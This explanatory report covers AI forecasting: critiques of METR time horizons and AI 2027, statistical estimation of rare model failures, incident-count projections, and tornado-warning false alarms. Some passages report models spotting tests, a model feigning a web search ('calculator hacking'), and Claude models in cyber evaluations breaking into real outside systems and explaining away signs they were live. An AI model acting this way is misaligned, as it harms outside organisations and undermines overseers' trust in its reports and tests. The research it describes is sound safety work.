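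METR concludes that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside the interval. That is true of each change alone, but most of them lower the 50% horizon. Using only private tasks and correcting for noisy human times together give 5 hours 20 minutes, at the bottom of the interval. At least one correction has the opposite effect. METR ignores failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

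The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% under every variation tested in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. If all the horizons are too long by the same factor, the trend line shifts but its slope stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for example if METR's longer tasks went to stronger programmers. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

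### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within the year. On METR's scale, by late 2026 the AI in the story completes tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 it completes tasks that take them more than a year.

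METR's trend alone would not reach those lengths so soon. The forecast behind the story gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time, the doublings take 6, 5.4, 4.9 months and so on. An infinite number of them would take 60 months in total, the same time as ten doublings at a steady six months each.

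There is a good argument that the doubling should speed up somewhat. An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. But the data give little indication of how strong the effect is. In the example, the two paths are less than two months apart after three doublings. METR notes that in a later model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, changing the setting for this effect alone can move the forecast date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The original model also had a bug in how it handled AI speeding up research. In a reply on *tdko's shortform*, the modellers wrote that fixing it made the model match past horizons much better but GPT-5's slightly worse.

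AI 2027 is set in 2027 because its authors thought that was the most likely single year, although their median estimates were later. The most likely year can still have a low probability. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and no other year more than 15%, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event probably won't happen that year.

A scenario can be scored on its dated numbers. For example, *AI 2027* expected AI to reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. Lifland and Kokotajlo combined several such measures and estimated that progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, and later 75%. At 65%, the 23 months between publication and the scenario's automated programmer in March 2027 would become 35, delaying it to March 2028. At 75%, it would arrive in November 2027.

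Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the story, because its events come without probabilities. A missed event does not refute it either, since its authors never expected every detail to come true. Testing their calibration would require the probabilities they published separately, which have kept changing. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines again in November 2026.

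### Unrealistic tasks and the 50% threshold

In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. He points out that a computer can score every task, that no task involves working with or against anyone else, and that few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. METR's own paper lists these differences from real work. Witkin also objects that METR timed too few people and chose a biased sample of its peers.

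METR accepts much of this criticism. It has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. But it argues that the growth rate of the horizons matters more than their length. If unrealistic tasks made every horizon ten times too long, horizons on real work would lag behind the chart by 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at the post-2023 rate. This argument fails if the gap between test tasks and real work is growing.

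METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

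The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% threshold. He argues that the main weakness of these systems is unreliability, which a chart based on a 50% success rate doesn't measure. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he adds that Mythos Preview "broke" the chart only at 50%, and that METR's tasks would still be hard enough to test the model at 80% or 95%.

METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and that measuring a 99% horizon would need about 300 varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. Extending its present curve to 99% is no substitute. For Opus 4.6, which had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, this gives roughly 20 seconds, which mainly reflects a few odd failures on easy tasks. Even the 80% figure could double with a different curve, so there is less room left to measure at 80% than Marcus suggests. But Marcus is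 right that an employer can't use a 50% horizon to decide what to delegate. It is more informative for someone worried about misuse, because an attacker who fails can often try again.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had objected earlier that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives this objection some support. Using results from 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

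### Naam's comparison with work inside companies

In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam compared the projections with data on how AI performs inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

Naam projected horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with every five additional ECI points. For the newest models, this pattern gives horizons 33 times the actual figure for OpenAI and 41 times the actual figure for Google. *AI 2027* projected horizons that were more than 100 times too long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June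 to October than either projection implied.

Part of the gap comes from extending the rule beyond METR's measurements. The highest 80% horizon METR had measured by May was 3 hours 6 minutes, for Mythos Preview, or about 12 times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's figure is for later models, so the true gap is probably larger. Naam acknowledges that people had expected a gap of up to ten times, because an expert in a particular field works much faster than METR's contractors.

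*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. This is a long extrapolation from two success rates per month, but it suggests that both sides could be right, because the agents got much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones.

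The mix of tasks may also lower the figures. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. If researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Still, Naam's comparison is the best evidence so far against reading METR's horizons as the length of real jobs AI can do.

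### Telling a bend from noise

Epoch AI tests for a change in trend by fitting the best scores over time with a single straight line and then with two lines that meet at a breakpoint. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement has to be large enough to justify the extra line. In December 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 before. By Naam's rule that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the horizon would have gone from doubling every seven and a half months to doubling every four. METR's long-run and post-2023 doubling times are similar to these two figures.

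The number of later models needed to detect a bend depends on how sharp the bend is and how widely models scatter around the trend. Suppose the scatter is a factor of 1.5 (one standard deviation), a new model arrives every two months, and the doubling time drops from seven months to four. The first new model should be 16% above the old line, which is well within the scatter. After eight months and four models, a standard test at the 5% level has about an even chance of detecting the bend. After a year and six models, the chance is over 90%. If the doubling time drops only to five and a half months, reaching 90% takes twelve models and two years.

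Those figures assume that the analyst knows the old trend exactly and chose the date of the bend beforehand. Someone who tries every possible date will find more bends in noise, and so needs stronger evidence. Measuring more models also doesn't remove an error common to all the measurements, such as a poor choice of tasks.

They also can't fix a distorted scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that telling whether AI progress is speeding up requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI has one. The easy stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is an example of this distortion. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, so the trend since 2024 starts inside that stretch and would look fast even if progress were steady.

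The horizon has kept growing quickly above 30 minutes, though. It rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November, doubling every 113 days. At the low end of Opus 4.5's interval, the doubling time would be six months, close to the old trend. METR's measurements suggest a real acceleration, but its size is very uncertain.

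## Estimating rare AI failures from tests and from past incidents

Time horizons measure what AI systems can do, not how often they will do something harmful. Forecasters estimate that frequency mainly from tests run before a model's release and records of past incidents.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance is 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000 and smaller when p is higher, so about 3 in 10,000 is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

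A rate of 3 in 10,000 would still produce 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The developer would need about three billion trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a billion.

The bound also assumes that the developer notices every failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, were more cautious when they searched about 700,000 ChatGPT responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. They relied on their search to find a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. This gave a bound of 0.003%, or about 29,000 failures per billion responses, compared with 0.0004% from the shortcut.

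Another assumption is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell test transcripts from real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, so the test may underestimate how often the model fails in real use, and running more trials of the same kind won't correct the error.

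### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass-or-fail test also doesn't show which passes were nearly failures. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so a query it refuses once might get a harmful answer one time in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

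Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Among n queries, the worst typically has an elicitation probability of about Q(n). A test of 1,000 queries gives estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) must be extrapolated.

The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the draws came from. Jones and colleagues assume one of the three, the Gumbel distribution, after converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

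ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. If the Gumbel assumption holds, the share of queries scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale once ψ is high enough:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. One query in n scores above the level that corresponds to Q(n), so setting S equal to 1/n gives that level:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

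Converting back gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). Jones and colleagues print the formula for ψ(n) with the sign of b reversed. They find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. They argue for the Gumbel distribution by analogy with the scaling laws of model training and then check how well it forecasts, but they don't prove that it is the right one of the three.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries finds that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and that the highest is one in 10,000. A developer who asked each query once would almost certainly see no failures. The values of −ln p at these two points are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in queries divided −ln p by 1.5. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase does the same (here a is −5.68 and b is −19.5):

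| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that the worst query gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.8 | 45% |

In a deployment of 100,000 queries, many would be nearly as likely to get a harmful answer as the worst one. Together, they give about a 12% chance of at least one harmful answer, even though no single query is likely to get one.

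The forecast is sensitive to the few highest scores. If the worst query in the test had an elicitation probability of one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%.

### How well the forecasts did

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely four versions of Anthropic's Claude were to give one particular harmful answer to each query. They then made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with much larger samples. As a simpler baseline, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, not just the top ten. The table shows the typical size of the errors, converted from averages on a logarithmic scale:

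| What they forecast | Error of the extreme-value method | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19-fold | 330-fold |

A 47-fold error is small relative to the range of the true values, which spanned roughly 40 orders of magnitude, and it hardly matters whether a probability is 10⁻³⁰ or 10⁻³². The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The dangerous errors for a developer deciding whether to release a model are forecasts that are too low, which occurred in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

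The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of danger because a model can give the same information in many ways. So in a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled up to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key piece of the harmful information. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of about 3 for the assumption that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test.

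They also tested whether Claude would choose to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, using multiple-choice questions and 100,000 sets of background instructions. On single questions, the average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When they averaged the answers to ten questions at a time, the baseline did about as well.

Forecasting was much easier in all these experiments than in real life because the test queries and the "deployment" queries came from the same generator. Deployment therefore brought more queries but no new kinds. The larger samples were also at most about a thousand times the size of the tests. The last row of the worked example, at a million times the size of the test, is far beyond the range tested.

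### Checks on real prompts and real use

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

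They explain that the method works only if the line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The developer could not predict these failures by extending a line through the scores of ordinary prompts.

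Schwarzer and Niekum also show that random variation in the top few scores usually makes the forecast too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that the method tends to overestimate. So the method tends to overestimate risk when its assumptions hold, but it can badly underestimate risk when they don't. Their remedy is to train the model until its highest scores follow a straight line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about three. The developer still has to know which failure to measure.

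Other recent methods have had easier tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) split 7,725 paraphrased harmful requests at random and used 30% of them to forecast the worst of the other 70%, so the simulated deployment was only a little over twice the size of the test set.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare failures in stages. For example, they might keep the worst tenth of a model's responses, vary the prompts that produced them, and keep the worst tenth again. Three such stages reach failures with a probability of one in 1,000, using only a few hundred trials. But a mathematical procedure generates the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't show how often users would encounter the failures.

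Williams and colleagues made the closest comparison with real use, although they measured failure rates directly instead of extrapolating to rarer failures. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they counted the same behaviours in live conversations. For GPT-5.4, they revised their predictions after its release, but before anyone on the team had seen the live counts.

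The predictions for three releases had a correlation of 0.91 with the live rates on a logarithmic scale. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the predictions got the direction right 84% of the time. Williams and colleagues had also registered a hypothesis that their GPT-5.4 predictions would be more accurate than assuming each rate stayed the same as the previous model's. The predictions were more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was no better. Individual forecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament similarly failed to beat a forecast of no change.

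Their worst prediction concerned a behaviour they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, and estimate that without these differences no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The differences seem fixable for chat, but they are harder to fix for AI agents, because the simulation also has to imitate the files, networks and other systems that agents' actions depend on.

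The simulation can't show much about very rare failures either. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing among a million simulated ones. Extreme-value forecasts are meant to estimate how often such failures occur, but none of these studies compared those forecasts with failures counted in live use.

### Forecasts from incident counts

Forecasters can also start from past failures. The AI Incident Database publicly lists events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, grouping all reports of one event into a single entry. Students and researchers who met through a forecasting hackathon used it to train a statistical model and projected that yearly incidents would rise 6- to 11-fold by 2030.

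The model uses Poisson regression, a standard method for modeling counts of independent events, and assumes the expected annual total grows by a constant factor each year. It allows the growth rate to change in 2021, when incidents began to rise faster, and gives recent years more weight. The median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, or about 44% a year. The 90% interval for 2030 is about 1,250 to 2,500.

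The "6- to 11-fold" figure compares this interval with the 2024 total of 215 incidents. Compared with the model's median for 2025, the rise would be about 4- to 8-fold.

The group ran a backtest by forecasting each of three years from the years before it. The baseline took the average of the previous three years and scaled it up by the average growth rate:

| Year | Actual incidents | Model | Baseline |
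|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | about 95 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 128 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 160 |

The model's average error was 16 incidents and the baseline's was 26, but the baseline was closer in two of the three years. The model's advantage came entirely from 2024, when a simpler rule would have done almost as well. Incidents had grown by 52% in 2023, and assuming the same growth again gives a forecast of 227 incidents for 2024, which is off by 12, compared with 11 for the model.

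The backtest provides even less evidence about the interval for 2030. The group adjusted the width of its intervals until they contained all three backtest results, so this coverage is no evidence that the width is right. The backtest also tested forecasts only one year ahead, while the headline forecast is for five years ahead and assumes that growth stays between roughly 33% and 53% a year throughout.

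The bigger problem is that the counts depend on how much AI is used and how many incidents are reported, as well as on how safe AI is. Suppose AI causes 1,000 harmful events in a year and 10% of them reach the database, for a count of 100. If AI use then doubles with no change in safety per use, and growing press interest raises the reported share to 15%, the count triples to 300.

Reporting is also uneven. One person compiled about half of the database's reports, so that person's interests and spare time could affect the trend. Entries arrive late, and another published count from the same database lists 233 incidents for 2024 instead of 215. Databases also differ in what they count. The OECD's incident tracker, for example, includes hazards, which haven't harmed anyone yet.

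Forecasts of such counts are at least easy to score. *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, asked how many events involving healthcare the OECD would record between February and May 2026. The OECD had recorded 59 in the same months of 2024 and 103 in 2025. At one point the crowd gave a 72.5% chance to a total between 105 and 134, up from 20% a day earlier. However, the total depends on the OECD's data collection as well as on how much harm AI does.

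A total also gives a minor error the same weight as a death. Sorting incidents by severity would help if people could agree on it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a study in which two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents from the database. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement was higher, at 0.56, on the risk levels defined in the EU's AI Act.

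MIT's tracker uses language models to sort the incidents because there are too many for people to read. Several of the eight models in the study agreed with the reviewers' consensus severity ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, which is a low bar. Four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After MIT rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human level of agreement on every type of rating. But MIT developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents it used to test them, and plans a larger study. Automated sorting can make the ratings more consistent but can't recover details missing from the original reports.

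### The security tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations.

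In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

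In July Anthropic regarded these incidents as closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour. It changed its view in September because the models had been reckless in pursuing their task and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. It also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

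None of the forecasts described above gave a probability for such an event. Jones and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about other kinds of misbehaviour, and Williams and colleagues made their predictions for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. LEAP's question about a major harm event set its threshold far above the harm in these cases. Anthropic says its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. That testing had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

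The incidents show how much a failure rate depends on the situations in the sample. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and at that rate a test of 10,000 runs would have no failures 65% of the time. The seven runs from all four incidents, out of 481 million transcripts, give a rate of about one in 69 million. But when Anthropic recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

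The failure was rare because it occurred in a rare situation. A test with no failures puts a bound on the failure rate only for the mix of situations it contains, so more runs of correctly configured exercises would not have revealed this failure. The runs also weren't independent, because the same outside partner had built all the exercises and four of the seven runs were attempts at the same one.

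For an extreme-value forecast, these incidents are the rare kind of input that Schwarzer and Niekum warn about. The method would also have needed a lot of model time, since each run lasted 10 to 34 hours. Sampling one exercise 500 times, as Jones and colleagues did with some of their queries, would take at least 5,000 hours. At 80%, there would also be little need to extrapolate.

It is harder to estimate how often a model in a security exercise can reach real systems. That depends mostly on the people who set up the exercise, who sometimes give the model access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions.

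Anthropic has added tests based on these incidents, and its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30% of runs. These results are hard to apply to the real world because the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

Forecasts of incident counts fail for different reasons. Poisson regression treats incidents as independent, but Anthropic searched for its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. The database can also include only incidents that become public. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. News reports such as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) appeared on 30 July, the day of Anthropic's disclosure and months after the earliest intrusions.

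Even a perfect record would barely have changed the total. The count model's median forecast for 2026 included 59 incidents in its AI safety failure category, and under a Poisson model that count would vary randomly by about eight either way. Anthropic's four incidents are within that variation, so the 2026 forecast could be accurate without indicating that they would happen.

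## Tornado warnings and the cost of false alarms

The US National Weather Service has far more experience with false alarms than anyone who forecasts AI incidents. It issues about 2,900 tornado warnings a year and checks them against what happened, according to *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* (2024) from its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). About seven in ten are false alarms, almost the same share as in Finley's 1884 forecasts. But Finley forecast for large districts, while a modern warning covers a storm's likely path, often for only 30 to 45 minutes.

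### How forecasters decide

The service's 122 local offices issue a warning when someone sees a tornado or radar indicates one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025). Radar can show that a storm is rotating, but many rotating storms never produce a tornado, and scientists don't fully understand why some do. Forecasters also consider the surrounding weather, reports from spotters and sometimes their instinct. If they waited for a confirmed sighting, people would have little time to shelter.

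A tornado warning is a false alarm unless a confirmed tornado occurs inside the warned area while the warning is in force. Holiday, Brooks and colleagues studied the National Weather Service's 2018 warnings, and their summary for NWC REU (2025), a student research programme, reports fewer false alarms in densely populated areas. They think population affects forecasters' decisions, but the pattern could also arise because more people are there to see and confirm a tornado.

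*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) models the decision to warn as a threshold on the strength of the evidence. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to show stronger evidence beforehand than storms that don't, but the two groups overlap, so a forecaster who demands stronger evidence will raise fewer false alarms and miss more tornadoes. Reducing both errors at once requires better science or instruments that separate the two groups more clearly.

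In the model, the evidence in each group follows a bell curve, and the averages of the two curves were recently about 1 to 1.35 standard deviations apart. Brooks and Correia assume that one in ten of the storms forecasters consider produces a tornado. The table applies their model to 1,000 such storms, with a separation of 1.2:

| Hit rate | Tornadoes warned, out of 100 | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
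|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 324 | 80% |
| 70% | 70 | 225 | 76% |
| 60% | 60 | 155 | 72% |
| 50% | 50 | 104 | 67% |
| 30% | 30 | 38 | 56% |

Lowering the hit rate from 70% to 50% cuts the number of false alarms by more than half, but 20 more tornadoes in every 100 strike without warning. The false alarm ratio drops by only nine percentage points, because the number of correct warnings also falls.

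The lower threshold produces 141 more warnings than the higher one, and 20 of those 141 are correct. Under the cost-loss rule, these extra warnings are worth issuing if taking shelter costs less than 14% of the loss it prevents. Brooks and Correia knew of no research that had estimated the costs.

### The change after Joplin

On 22 May 2011 a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, although the weather service had warned the city. The service's inquiry found that most of the residents it interviewed did not shelter when they first heard the sirens, but looked for further signs of danger. Most had become used to hearing sirens. *Do we warn too much* (Davies, 2011) quotes a nurse at a Joplin hospital: "We get warnings and sirens all the time." People gave these accounts after the disaster, so the accounts can't show how many more would have sheltered if there had been fewer sirens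 before it.

After Joplin, the service came under pressure to reduce false alarms. In 2011, it warned of 70% of tornadoes before they formed. That share fell to 50% in 2016, and the false alarm ratio fell too. For tornadoes with advance warning, the average lead time fell from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes in 2012–2016.

Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing warnings, since their ability to tell storms that produce tornadoes from those that don't barely changed. Severe thunderstorm warnings support this, because nobody had pressed for fewer false alarms there and performance hardly changed in 2012. Offices also began issuing more 30-minute tornado warnings and fewer 45-minute ones, which explains part of the fall in hit rate and lead time. The hit rate fell most for weak tornadoes, so the loss of protection was probably smaller than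 it appears from the overall figures.

Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, reviewed performance up to 2022 for the Commerce Department's inspector general:

| Measure | Target | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | at least 72% | around 60%; target not met since 2011 |
| False alarm ratio | at most 71% | target met in 9 of the last 12 years |
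| Lead time | at least 13 minutes | about 8 minutes since 2017; target not met since 2011 |

The eight-minute average follows from other figures in the evaluation and counts tornadoes without any warning as zero. It slightly overstates how much warning comes before touchdown, because the service averages lead time over every minute that a tornado is on the ground. In December 2022, for example, an office near Dallas issued a warning seven minutes after a tornado had touched down, yet the official lead time was 2.65 minutes. Measuring only to the moment of touchdown would lower the national average by 0.85 minutes.

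Since 2008, the service has met its lead-time target for the strongest tornadoes, those with winds above 135 miles an hour. These make up only about 3% of all tornadoes, so this success has little effect on the national average.

### Whether false alarms make people stop responding

The strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from casualties. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the false alarm ratio in each area. After controlling for tornado strength, warning time and other factors, the study estimated that areas with a ratio one standard deviation higher had 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. But it had no data on whether people sheltered, and areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons it didn't measure.

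For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of 17 counties within weeks of a tornado or tornado warning there between 2008 and 2010, and asked what they had done. For every ten percentage points higher a county's false alarm ratio was, residents' odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and their odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

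The same people didn't seem to notice how many false alarms there were. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2, although more than half of warnings were false in most of the counties. The actual ratio did not predict people's ratings once the researchers allowed for other factors, and the ratings did not predict whether people took action. The ratings may have been low partly because 35% thought of a false alarm as a warning given without good reason, which would exclude most of the warnings the service counts as false.

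This makes the effect on behaviour harder to explain. Some other difference between the counties could have caused it, and the sample is too limited to rule that out, because the 804 people lived in 17 counties and there are only 17 different false alarm ratios to compare. Only 11% of the households responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, surveyed 4,162 people online in twelve south-eastern states in 2016. On average, respondents thought that 39% of local warnings were false, while the actual figure for their counties was about 87%. Perceived and actual false alarm rates were almost uncorrelated, and the actual rate did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had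 acted.

When Lim and colleagues asked people how they would react to a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings, and 38% said they would second-guess them. People mainly reported feeling relieved and grateful after a false alarm.

This study could have missed a real effect. The counties averaged only about 13 warnings each in five years, so their false alarm ratios were imprecise, and 30% of respondents lived where every warning had been false. Lim and colleagues also cite two studies with contrary results. One found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both reduced trust in the weather service and people's stated willingness to respond. The other found that people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to seek shelter.

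If the effect is real, the best threshold depends on its size. Suppose forecasters use the higher threshold from the model, with a 50% hit rate, and 60% of people who receive a warning act on it. Then 30% of the people in the path of a tornado are warned and act. At the lower threshold, the hit rate is 70%, but the false alarm ratio is nine points higher. By Trainor and colleagues' estimate, about 56% of people would then act on a warning, so 39% of those in a tornado's path would be warned and act. The lower threshold would protect fewer people than the higher one only if the response rate fell below 43%.

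Simmons and Sutter were less optimistic about issuing more warnings. They concluded that the harm from extra false alarms would roughly cancel the benefit of detecting more tornadoes, so moving the threshold either way would not reduce casualties. Neither estimate supports the service's decision to raise the threshold after Joplin as a way to save lives, though fewer false alarms do spare people disruption and lost time.

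### Smaller areas, damage labels and probabilities

To make each warning more useful, the service also stopped warning whole counties in October 2007 and began drawing each warning around the storm's likely path. Brooks and Correia found no visible effect on hit rates or lead times, but a false alarm that covers a smaller area disturbs fewer people. The false alarm ratio doesn't reflect this benefit because it counts all false alarms equally, regardless of area.

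In 2012 some National Weather Service offices began adding statements to their warnings about how much damage a tornado could do. Forecasters can now label the threat "considerable" or "catastrophic", and they reserve the highest level, a tornado emergency, for the most dangerous cases. This lets them warn early about a storm that may not produce a tornado without making every warning sound the same. It is unclear whether the labels work, because Bewley and colleagues found that the service has no data on how the public responds to its messages.

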